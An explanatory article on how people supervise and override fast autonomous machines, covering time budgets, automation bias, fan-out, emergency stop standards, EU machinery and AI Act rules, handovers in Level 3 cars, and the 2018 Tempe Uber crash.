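# Human supervision and override of autonomous machines that must act quickly

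## What supervising a fast machine involves

In human supervision of an autonomous machine, the machine carries out a physical task by itself while a person keeps some authority over it. The person may stand beside a robot arm in a factory, sit at the wheel of a car that steers itself, or watch a drone from another continent. Chemical plants, power stations and airliners had automatic controllers, with people supervising them, decades before the present wave of artificial intelligence. Speed makes some cases hard. A car, a diving aircraft or an incoming missile can leave only a few seconds between the first sign of trouble and the harm, so a person with full formal authority may have no chance to use it.

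### Three forms of authority

Under approval authority, the machine may not act until a person says yes, just as a petrol pump stays shut until the cashier releases it. Under veto authority, the machine acts unless a person stops it in time. Lift doors, for example, close after a few seconds unless someone presses the button. Advance limits are bounds on place, time, targets or number of actions that people set before the machine starts. A household thermostat switches the heating on and off all day with nobody watching, based on the temperature the owner picked in the morning. One machine can combine several of these controls. A robot lawnmower, for example, has both a boundary wire and a stop button.

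Engineers and soldiers more often speak of a person "in the loop" or "on the loop". *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, by the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026), defines the terms as the military uses them. A person in the loop has a direct role in the system's decisions. A person on the loop can override a system that needs no human input. US weapons policy has a category for weapons that an operator supervises this way. "Off the loop" means that nobody can guide or override the system after its launch. The three terms correspond roughly to approval, veto and relying on advance limits alone.

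Labels such as "on the loop" leave out what the person can see, how long the person has to act, and whether a command will still have any effect. One supervisor on the loop might stand next to a slow conveyor belt with a hand on the stop switch. Another might have delayed video from a dozen vehicles and be able to halt them only over a radio link that sometimes drops out. Only the first can be relied on to stop anything. Wood makes a similar point about weapons, noting that an operator may have to press a button for every shot and still not understand the situation, or the machine's limitations, well enough to control it meaningfully.

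Wood also defends a more disputed claim, that limits set in advance can amount to real control by themselves. The campaign groups Article 36 and Human Rights Watch have called for human control over each attack. Wood replies that such a rule would forbid missile defences already in service, which often work with nobody in or on the loop. His example is an anti-tank weapon whose sensors cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer. Its users can keep it away from farms and building sites, send it out at night, and program it to deactivate after a set time. This is a fair answer as long as the users know the place well. If a bulldozer turns up where nobody expected one, the limits do not help, and by then no one can intervene.

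### The time budget

Supervision can prevent harm only if all the steps from the first sign of a problem to the end of the dangerous motion fit into the time available:

*time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to transmit + time to stop < time left*

The time budget runs from the first sign of a problem until the harm can no longer be prevented, which for a collision is the moment of contact. A vehicle covers less ground as it slows down, so the budget for braking is easier to calculate in metres.

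Suppose a remote supervisor is watching a vehicle that moves at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). The supervisor needs 2 seconds to notice a hazard, understand it and decide to brake. The command takes 0.3 seconds to cross the link, and the brakes slow the vehicle at 6 m/s². During the first 2.3 seconds the vehicle travels 10 × 2.3 = 23 metres at full speed. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, 100/12, or about 8 metres. The vehicle stops after about 31 metres and 4 seconds.

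The vehicle can stop in time for a pedestrian who steps out 40 metres ahead. If the pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, the brakes have only 2 metres to slow the vehicle, and it arrives at 8.7 metres per second, hardly slower than if nobody had been watching. Better brakes would change little, because the vehicle covers almost three-quarters of its stopping distance before they engage. At double the speed, the stopping distance grows to about 79 metres. If a sensor on the vehicle triggered the brakes within 0.2 seconds, the vehicle would stop from its original speed in about 10 metres. The 2-second delay is for someone already watching the road. Researchers have separately timed drivers who have to take over from an automatic system.

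In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that an operator can shut a plant down by hand if the process can run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If a failure takes only a few seconds, she wrote, the response has to be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

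Faster computing does not always give the person more time. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) discusses proposals to use AI to detect nuclear missile launches, which typically leave less than 30 minutes before impact. Quicker detection is meant to give leaders longer to think. But a false alarm could start a war, so somebody has to check the machine's output. In the inequality, faster detection shortens "notice", but checking lengthens "understand" and may use up the time saved.

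### Two errors, and what silence means

A machine that works from uncertain information can take a wrong action, or it can take a needed action too late or not at all. Designers can usually make one error rarer by making the other more common, for instance by changing how strong a sensor signal must be before the brakes engage. Reducing both requires better information.

The right balance depends on what each error costs. Imagine 100 alarms to which no supervisor responds in time. Ten are genuine and 90 are false. The designer has to choose a default: act on every unanswered alarm, or hold back. With invented costs, the totals are:

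| Default when nobody answers | A missed action costs 20, a wrong one costs 1 | A missed action costs 1, a wrong one costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 90 × 1 = 90 | 90 × 20 = 1,800 |
| Hold back | 10 × 20 = 200 | 10 × 1 = 10 |

In the middle column, acting is better even though nine in ten alarms are false. An industrial robot that stops whenever its sensor seems to detect a person belongs in this column, because a needless stop loses a little production while a failure to stop may kill someone. In the right-hand column, holding back is better, although the sensor and its alarms are the same. More generally, acting is the better default when the chance that the alarm is genuine exceeds *W*/(*W* + *M*), where *W* is the harm from acting wrongly and *M* is the harm from failing to act when needed. That threshold is about 5% in the middle column and about 95% in the right-hand one. The formula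 doesn't help people agree on the size of each harm, which is most of what they dispute in air defence, where either error can kill many people.

What a machine should do when part of it breaks also depends on the harm each response would cause. Fail-safe design means that a fault puts the machine into a safe state, which it can hold without causing serious harm. For example, a spring closes a lift's brakes and electric power holds them open, so a power cut stops the car. This works because a stationary lift is harmless. Fail-operational design keeps the machine working after a fault because stopping at once would be dangerous, and it usually requires duplicate sensors, computers or power supplies. Bainbridge made the same distinction, writing that a system should shut down automatically where shutdown is simple and cheap, and that the difficulties begin with processes that somebody or something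 must stabilise instead, such as an aircraft in the air.

Silence from the supervisor is a similar fault. It may mean agreement, hesitation, inattention or a broken radio link, and the machine often cannot detect which. Under approval authority the machine does nothing until the supervisor agrees, while under veto authority it goes ahead unless the supervisor objects. Approval therefore suits cases where doing nothing is safe and a wrong action is the worse error. It would be a poor rule for a system that pulls an aircraft out of a dive, since a pilot who has lost consciousness cannot give permission. Veto suits that system much better, but it also lets a machine go ahead when the supervisor is merely inattentive. Under advance limits the supervisor is normally silent, and the outcome depends on how well people chose the limits.

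### Why watching is hard

The supervisor described so far pays attention and knows what is going on. Bainbridge gave reasons to doubt that automation leaves such a person in place. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper problem is that the plant has an automatic controller because it is quicker and more accurate than a person, so the person cannot check its decisions as it makes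 them and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. A good controller may even hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Taking over is no easier. Manual skill fades without use, and a formerly expert operator who has spent months watching may overcorrect and make the process swing around its target. Operators also need time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act quickly doesn't have that time and must work from minimal information, when something unusual has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than normal. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step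 in, may need the largest investment in training. The paper draws on other people's studies and industrial experience and includes no experiment of its own.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, ran an experiment on situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around you, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a problem, and compared different levels of human control over it. Then the expert system failed and people had to decide by themselves. Low situation awareness went together with slower decisions after the failure, and the amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was a shift from active to passive processing,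 because people who are given an answer understand the situation less well than people who work it out. Navigation decisions are slower than emergency stops, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but doesn't show how much time a supervisor would need in an emergency.

If passivity is the cause, the obvious remedy is to leave people part of the work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels of automation as a way to do that. The evidence is thin. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reports only a few systematic studies, with "somewhat mixed results". After twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, Jamieson and Skraaning report that human factors models have been of little use in predicting how well people perform. That is a good reason not to assume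 that a laboratory result applies to a particular crew, but it does not disprove the half-hour limit on attention. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises the field for treating variability in human performance as a liability when few of its own solutions would work without it.

Automation bias affects even attentive supervisors. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, even, as Amoroso and colleagues note, despite warning signals or contrary information. It can produce both errors described above, since a person may approve a wrong action or do nothing because no alarm has sounded. Incentives can make the bias worse, because an operator who wrongly overrides the machine takes the blame, while one who follows a bad recommendation can blame the machine.

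Approval authority gives less protection against this than one might expect. Amoroso and colleagues discuss press investigations by +972 Magazine and Local Call into AI systems that the Israeli military allegedly used to list bombing targets in Gaza. One source told the reporters that people often served as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was male. The account rests on anonymous testimony, but if it is right, a person approved every target and the approval was close to worthless. According to the sources, time was short because superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Amoroso and colleagues call this induced scarcity of time. An organisation can remove it by changing its own demands, which it cannot do when the scarcity is inherent in the physics of the situation, as with a missile in flight.

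### How many machines one person can supervise

One of the attractions of autonomy is that a single person can look after several machines. The standard estimate of how many is called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), built it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time, which they treat more loosely as "interaction effort", is how long a person needs to bring it back up. The estimate is then:

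*fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1*

If a robot runs for 50 seconds unattended and then needs 10 seconds of help, a person can serve five others while it runs, so the fan-out is six.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), tested a similar formula that uses the time a robot stays usefully active in place of neglect time. Eight people at a time raced for prize money to find targets in simulated mazes, with 18 robots available to each. A person kept an average of 1.46 robots active when using simple ones that stopped at an obstacle, and 5.11 when the robots planned a path around nearby obstacles. For a robot of middling ability, which bounced off obstacles, a fivefold increase in speed cut fan-out, the average number kept active, from 4.44 to 1.62. For the fastest of the simple robots it was 0.89, so a person could not keep even one active all the time. Faster robots run into trouble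 sooner, so each needs attention more often. Since the simulated robots never crashed, people may have trusted them more than they would trust real ones.

The formula describes an ideal. It assumes identical, independent machines and a person who attends to them one after another. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that it also ignores false alarms. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a machine spends waiting, either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator has not noticed the problem. Noticing alone, they write, can take from seconds to minutes. Waiting time joins interaction time in the denominator:

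*fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

Adding 15 seconds of waiting to the earlier robot example lowers the estimate from six to three (50/25 + 1). In Cummings and Mitchell's simulations of uncrewed aircraft, including the waits lowered predicted capacity by up to 67%, and loss of situation awareness caused the most delay. Predicted capacity still fell by 36% under management by exception, a highly automated scheme in which the operator steps in only to correct problems. Cummings and Mitchell treat even the corrected figure as an upper limit, not a forecast of what a given operator can manage, and they cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed markedly worse.

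The formula has another weakness for machines that need a response within seconds, because it uses averages and treats waiting as a period of poorer performance. That is acceptable for a search robot stuck behind a rock. But if two of the vehicles from the braking example need a stop command in the same 4 seconds, a supervisor who handles them one at a time will be too late for one of them, even if the rest of the shift has been quiet.

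## Emergency stops on industrial and mobile machines

Most factory machines, such as a conveyor, a lathe or a robot arm bolted to the floor, are harmless once they stand still, and a needless stop does little harm. Factories can therefore let anyone nearby stop the machine, including people who don't understand what has gone wrong. The red emergency button is the simplest form of veto authority. It is meant as a last resort, after guards and sensors that need no human decision.

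### What an emergency stop must do

The International Organization for Standardization's *Safety of machinery — Emergency stop function — Principles for design* (ISO 13850, 2015) covers all machines, whatever energy drives them, except hand-held or hand-operated machines and those on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. According to Leuze, a manufacturer of safety sensors, the standard requires a red button on a yellow background that people can recognise without thinking and operate easily at all times. The button must stop the entire machine unless doing so would itself cause hazards.

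*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the European Union's Machinery Regulation, contains similar rules. It requires a device that stops the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". The stop command must stay in force until someone deliberately releases the device, and releasing it may only permit a restart, not cause one. Otherwise a worker who hit the button and then let go to pull a colleague free could set the machine moving again. The emergency stop must work in every operating mode, and it must back up other safeguards, not replace them.

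"Stop" can mean several things to an engineer. IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories:

| Category | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The control system cuts power to the motors at once |
| 1 | The motors slow the machine under control, and the power goes off when it has stopped |
| 2 | The motors slow the machine under control, and the power stays on |

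A category 0 stop needs very little of the machine to be working, but without a brake the moving parts coast. A circular saw blade can stay dangerous for some time after the power is cut, so the Machinery Regulation requires woodworking machines to have an automatic brake where someone might touch the tool as it runs down. A category 1 stop uses the motors as brakes, so a robot arm can slow down along its programmed path instead of lurching to a halt, but the controller and drives have to keep working while the machine slows down. A category 2 stop suits a pause in production, since the machine holds its position under power and can resume quickly. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because a motor that still has power could move again if the controller failed. Even for an ordinary stop with the power left on, the Regulation requires the machine to monitor whether it stays still.

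### How the severity of an injury enters the design

A stop function can itself fail. A relay contact may weld shut, or a sensor may stop detecting people while still signalling that the area is clear. Under ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, the tolerable rate of such failures depends on the harm that could follow.

For example, a robot arm might stack 20-kilogram sacks on pallets in a cell fenced on three sides. A worker walks in through the open side about every ten minutes to change the pallet, and a laser scanner near the floor stops the arm when it detects the worker's legs. (ISO has separate standards for such installations. IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots* reports that thorough revisions of both parts of ISO 10218, one for industrial robots and one for robot cells, came out in February 2025.)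 The designer wants to know how reliable the scanner, the logic behind it and the circuit that stops the arm must be.

The risk graph in ISO 13849-1 gives the answer in three steps. First, would an injury be slight, meaning normally reversible, or serious, meaning irreversible or fatal? An arm that pins someone against a pallet can kill, so the answer is serious. Next comes exposure, which is either seldom and short, or frequent or long. The standard's guidance is to choose "frequent" if people enter more often than once every 15 minutes, as they do here. The last step is whether a person could avoid the harm if the stop failed. This arm swings quickly from behind a stack of sacks, so the designer answers "scarcely possible". The three answers lead to a required performance level between a, the least demanding, and e:

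| Level | Answers that lead to it (injury, exposure, avoidance) | Dangerous failures per million hours must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| a | Slight, seldom, possible | 100 |
| b | Slight, seldom, scarcely possible; or slight, frequent, possible | 10 |
| c | Slight, frequent, scarcely possible; or serious, seldom, possible | 3 |
| d | Serious, seldom, scarcely possible; or serious, frequent, possible | 1 |
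| e | Serious, frequent, scarcely possible | 0.1 |

The sack-stacking cell needs level e. If it runs 6,000 hours a year and its stop function only just meets the limit, a dangerous failure should occur about once in 1,700 years. A thousand such cells would have about one failure every 20 months, whereas at level c they could have 18 a year. A dangerous failure injures somebody only if a person walks in before anyone has discovered it, so designers use duplicate channels that check each other.

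In the graph, going from a slight to a serious injury always raises the requirement by two levels, while a change in exposure or avoidance raises it by one. Instead of buying a more reliable circuit, the designer can change the cell so that the requirement is lower. If a separate, equally dependable function limits the arm to a very low speed whenever someone may be inside, the worker has time to step away, so the scanner's stop function needs only level d.

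The third answer is the method's weak point, because whether a worker could dodge a moving arm is a matter of judgement. Two competent engineers who disagree about it will arrive at limits that differ by a factor of ten. The failure rates also cover only equipment, not the chance that a person fails to press a button when they should.

### How time becomes distance

A perfectly reliable scanner is still useless if it detects the worker too late. ISO 13855 converts the time budget into a minimum distance between the point of detection and the danger zone. In the form used in its 2010 edition, the formula is:

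*S = K × T + C*

*S* is the separation distance. *K* is a person's approach speed, which the standard sets at 1,600 millimetres per second for walking. *T* is the total time from detection until the dangerous motion has ended. *C* is an allowance for how far a body can reach past the sensor before the sensor reacts. For a scanner that watches a horizontal plane, *C* is 1,200 millimetres minus 0.4 times the height of the plane, with a minimum of 850 millimetres. An outstretched arm passes above such a plane, so the hand may be well ahead of the legs that the scanner detects.

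Suppose the scanner in the robot cell watches a plane 300 millimetres above the floor, which makes *C* 1,080 millimetres. The scanner takes 0.1 seconds to react, the control circuit another 0.1 seconds, and the arm 0.4 seconds to stop, so *T* is 0.6 seconds. Then:

*S = 1,600 × 0.6 + 1,080 = 2,040 millimetres*

The scanner must therefore detect a person at least 2 metres from the nearest point that the arm or its load can reach. If a heavier load lengthens the arm's stopping time from 0.4 to 0.9 seconds, the distance grows to 2.84 metres. Brake wear also lengthens the stopping time, so a distance that was adequate when the cell opened can become too short without any decision or visible change. The formula also assumes that people walk. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.8 metres before the arm with its original load stopped, and could reach it with an outstretched hand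 while it was still moving.

If the robot is stopped by a colleague standing beside an emergency stop button instead of by the scanner, the worker walks 4 metres before the motion ends. This assumes the earlier 2 seconds for an attentive person to react, plus 0.5 seconds for the circuit and the arm. Few factories can leave that much space around every robot. This is why the law allows an emergency stop only as a backup to other safeguards. The button is more useful where danger builds slowly, as when a conveyor jams, or where someone is already caught and a quick stop can limit the injury.

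### Supervising mobile machines from a distance

Fences and fixed scanners cannot protect people from a machine that drives around a warehouse or quarry, because the danger zone moves with the machine. The 2006 European directive assumed that a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movements. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces it, adds a category called "autonomous mobile machinery" for machines that perform all their essential safety functions within their area without permanent interaction with an operator. It also defines a supervisor for these machines. It excludes cars, aircraft and weapons, which other rules cover.

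The supervisor uses what the Machinery Regulation calls the supervisory function, a device for "remote non permanent surveillance" that receives information and alerts and sends limited orders. The information must give a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning in its travel and working area. The device must also alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations, present or impending, that need intervention. The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state, and so cannot steer it around an obstacle just to finish the job.

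To protect bystanders, the machine's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while carrying out a supervisor's order. If someone is standing in front of a warehouse truck when the supervisor commands a start, the truck's own protective stop should therefore override the command. Under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can confine the machine to a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, or equip it to detect people, domestic animals and obstacles nearby. The risk assessment may call for both. If the machine learns, the Regulation also requires its control system to keep it within the task and movement space defined for it in advance, and learning must not alter settings in a way that could create a hazard.

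This division of labour fits the evidence on human attention. Another part of the Machinery Regulation directs designers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. Bainbridge thought people could not sustain such monitoring. With alerts and "non permanent" surveillance, the supervisor does not have to watch the machine continuously.

A supervisor who does not respond is a harder case. The Machinery Regulation bars a machine from operating when its supervisory function is inactive, but an active function means only that the device is on and working. The supervisor may be busy with another machine or taking a break. The provision sets no maximum response time and no limit on the number of machines per supervisor, so manufacturers and employers are left to decide how many machines one person can supervise. Losing the connection must not lead to a hazardous situation, but the Regulation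 does not specify how many seconds may pass before the supervisory function counts as inactive. The rules are stricter for machines that a remote driver controls directly. These must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, a safety-related fault appears, or no validation signal arrives within a specified time.

Under the Machinery Regulation, the supervisory function may allow the supervisor's actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. This is sensible for starting a machine, but stopping is on the same list of actions. On a literal reading, a supervisor whose video has just failed could not send a stop command, just when it might matter most. The Regulation requires elsewhere that nothing impede manual or automatic stopping, and a sensible manufacturer would follow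 that rule, but the two provisions remain in tension. The Regulation's general section on stopping, including the emergency stop, does not resolve this because it does not apply to the travelling function of mobile machines.

All this becomes binding on 20 January 2027, the date set by a July 2023 correction to the Machinery Regulation. Until then the 2006 directive applies. Two later laws amended the Regulation without changing the date, one in 2024 on goods needed in a crisis and one in July 2026 on artificial intelligence. A government note published by the Northern Ireland Assembly after the second amendment still gives the same date.

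### The stop button in the AI Act

A mobile machine may use a camera and a trained neural network to detect people around it. The Machinery Regulation applies its strictest conformity checks to safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour. Such components may also count as "high-risk" under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which has its own stop requirement.

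Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as currently worded on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Article 14 sets no response time. It also presupposes that a safe state exists and that the system can reach it. This condition is easy to meet for software that sorts job applications but harder for a two-legged robot, which may fall if it stops suddenly.

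Article 14 was due to apply to the first high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed this, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of them.

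Under the Omnibus, Article 14 no longer applies directly to machines. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, which are to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, describes the aim as reorganising the duties without abolishing them, and adds that their effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain. From January 2027, a machine with an AI safety component will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's rules on stopping and supervision, but the equivalent of Article 14 may not apply until about eighteen months later.

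The Omnibus also narrows the range of systems affected. A component performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A vision system that stops a truck when it detects a person qualifies. The definition also covers components whose malfunction would endanger someone, so software that picks the truck's fastest route is included only if its failure would put someone at risk.

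### When cutting the power is dangerous

The discussion so far has assumed that a machine is safe when it is stationary with the power off. That assumption is already weaker when a robot arm is holding something. A gripper that holds sacks by suction will drop them once the vacuum is gone, and an arm without brakes will sink under its own weight. The Machinery Regulation therefore requires that no moving part, and no piece the machine is holding, fall or fly off when the power supply or communication link fails. It also requires that a stopped part not drift dangerously from its position. A spring can keep the gripper closed, and a brake like those used in lifts can clamp the joint. But a clamped arm may keep a trapped person pinned. For such cases, the Regulation requires the emergency stop, where necessary, to trigger or permit "certain safeguard movements", such as opening the jaws of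 a press.

A walking robot is harder to stop safely because it stays upright only through constant small corrections. If an emergency stop cuts the power to its legs, it falls over. A robot 1.7 metres tall can land on anyone within about that distance roughly a second after the button is pressed, and that may well be the person who pressed it.

The other stop categories solve only part of the problem. In a category 1 stop, the robot would kneel or sit down under control and then switch off. That takes a second or more, during which its battery, motors, computer and balance sensors must all keep working, and a fault in one of them may be the reason for the stop. A robot that can always sit down safely therefore needs some fail-operational design, so that it can finish the movement after a fault. In a category 2 stop, the robot would stay standing and keep balancing, but anyone who approached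 would be next to a powered machine that may be faulty. A wide stance or four legs may make a fall less likely or less harmful, but a four-legged robot can also depend on active balance.

Existing law does not fit these machines well. The Machinery Regulation requires machinery to be stable enough not to overturn or fall, and an interruption of power must not create a hazard. It exempts a machine from having an emergency stop if the device would not reduce the risk. A manufacturer might try to use that exemption for a walking robot, but the argument looks weak because a stop that lets the robot kneel would usually reduce the risk. If the state of the art does not allow a machine to meet every objective, the Regulation requires its design to come as close as possible. The manufacturer then needs to know what "as close as possible" means for a robot that can fall.

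A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is supposed to provide that detail. *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether they move on legs, wheels or something else. MTA, a British trade association, gave April 2025 as the deadline for British comments on the proposal. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a project, begun in January 2026, to adopt the standard in Europe.

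In June 2026 ISO listed the document as a committee draft at the start of its consultation. National standards bodies normally vote on a further draft next, so manufacturers are unlikely to have a finished text before 2027. The standard will apply only to industrial workplaces that bar or restrict public access, and it will not cover robots that a person steers continuously by remote control. A planned second part will deal with integrating the robots into particular applications. The relevant standard for robots in homes and shops is ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, whose new edition was at the final approval stage in June 2026.

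## Cars that hand control back to the driver

A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway endangers its occupants and the traffic behind, so carmakers cannot copy the factory rule of stopping whenever something is wrong. One alternative is to let the car drive while a person behind the wheel stays ready to take over on request but may otherwise look away from the road. Engineers call this conditional automation, or Level 3 on the 0-to-5 scale published by the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, the car can steer and brake, but the driver must keep watching the road.

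### What the car must do before, during and after a request

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs "automated lane keeping systems", which drive the car on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h. Since January 2023 the regulation has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h.

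A handover begins with a transition demand, the car's request that the driver take over. The reason may be a planned event, such as the motorway exit, or an unplanned one, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. For a planned event, the car must ask early enough that it can still stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. As soon as the demand starts, Regulation No. 157 requires the car to switch off any built-in display that the driver was using for something else, but the car cannot switch off a handheld phone.

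The warnings must become more insistent within four seconds and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre. This normally starts no sooner than ten seconds after the demand started, but it may start at once after a severe failure. The car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². A car approved for lane changes may be able to reach the hard shoulder, while others stop in their lane.

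At 130 km/h a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres, so the car must keep driving safely for more than half a kilometre after it first requests a takeover. This requires fail-operational design, because a sensor failure may have just triggered the request.

If a load falls off the lorry in front, the car must respond by itself, without waiting the ten seconds for the driver to take over. Regulation No. 157 defines a collision risk as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² could not prevent the collision. The car then performs an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as necessary or swerving, to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

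The driver can override the system at any time by steering, braking or accelerating, but the car may weaken or ignore an input that would cause an imminent collision.

### How long drivers take

The average driver seems to need much less than ten seconds to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, in which the average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent or when the request came as a sound or vibration, and slower when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect. People who had already been through a takeover in the same experiment were faster, so laboratory results probably underestimate how long a driver would take after months without a takeover request.

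Averages also hide the slowest people. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, put 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h) and asked them to take over when there was no emergency. The times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds:

| | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | about 4.5 seconds | 1.9 to 25.7 seconds |
| Doing a second task | about 6 seconds | 3.2 to 21 seconds |

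The slowest response, 25.7 seconds, came from a driver with no second task. Nothing was urgent, so some drivers may have taken their time, and this figure doesn't show how slow they would be in a crisis. On the other hand, the oldest participant was 52, and a sample of 26 is too small to estimate the response time of the slowest driver in a thousand.

A rule that gave distracted drivers exactly the median takeover time would be too short for half of them. Eriksson and Stanton criticised the habit of designing handovers around means and medians. Adding a fixed safety margin to the average is not a reliable fix, because Zhang and colleagues found that conditions that raise the average takeover time also tend to widen the gap between typical drivers and the slowest. Martens and Zhang (2020) note in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions are outliers in the distribution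 of takeover times.

Under Regulation No. 157, if a driver needs 15 seconds to take back control, the car starts slowing to a stop, perhaps in a live traffic lane. The regulation replaces the danger of a late takeover with the danger of a stationary car. This is safer only if stops are rare and following traffic can see the stopped car in time. If one handover in a thousand ended this way, a fleet with a million handovers a year would make a thousand such stops.

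### Touching the wheel and driving well

Experimenters usually stop timing a takeover when the driver touches the controls or switches the automation off, but driving well takes longer. Martens and Zhang warn that the meta-analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well they drove. In a 2014 simulator experiment by Merat and colleagues, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A car at 130 km/h travels more than a kilometre in that time, with the automatic system already off.

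A fast takeover may be a bad sign if the driver grabs the wheel before understanding the traffic. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025), a systematic review, covers takeover time, the time allowed and the quality of driving together. It cites the finding by Zhang and colleagues that drivers with more time generally take longer to respond but drive better afterwards. The review calls the gap between the time allowed and the time taken the "takeover buffer". Because drivers use some of the extra time, a longer limit enlarges the buffer by less than the number of seconds added, but drivers seem to use that time well.

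Better warnings may help drivers take over sooner without rushing them. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, estimates that takeover alerts shorten takeover time by about 65% and that head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, shorten it by about 15%. These figures do not show whether drivers understand the road any sooner.

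### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, but its operator had to watch the road throughout, with her hands hovering over the wheel. She could override the car but was not guaranteed a warning before she needed to.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

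| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | How the software classified the woman | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 72 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
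| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 63 | – | The operator turns the wheel |

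The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

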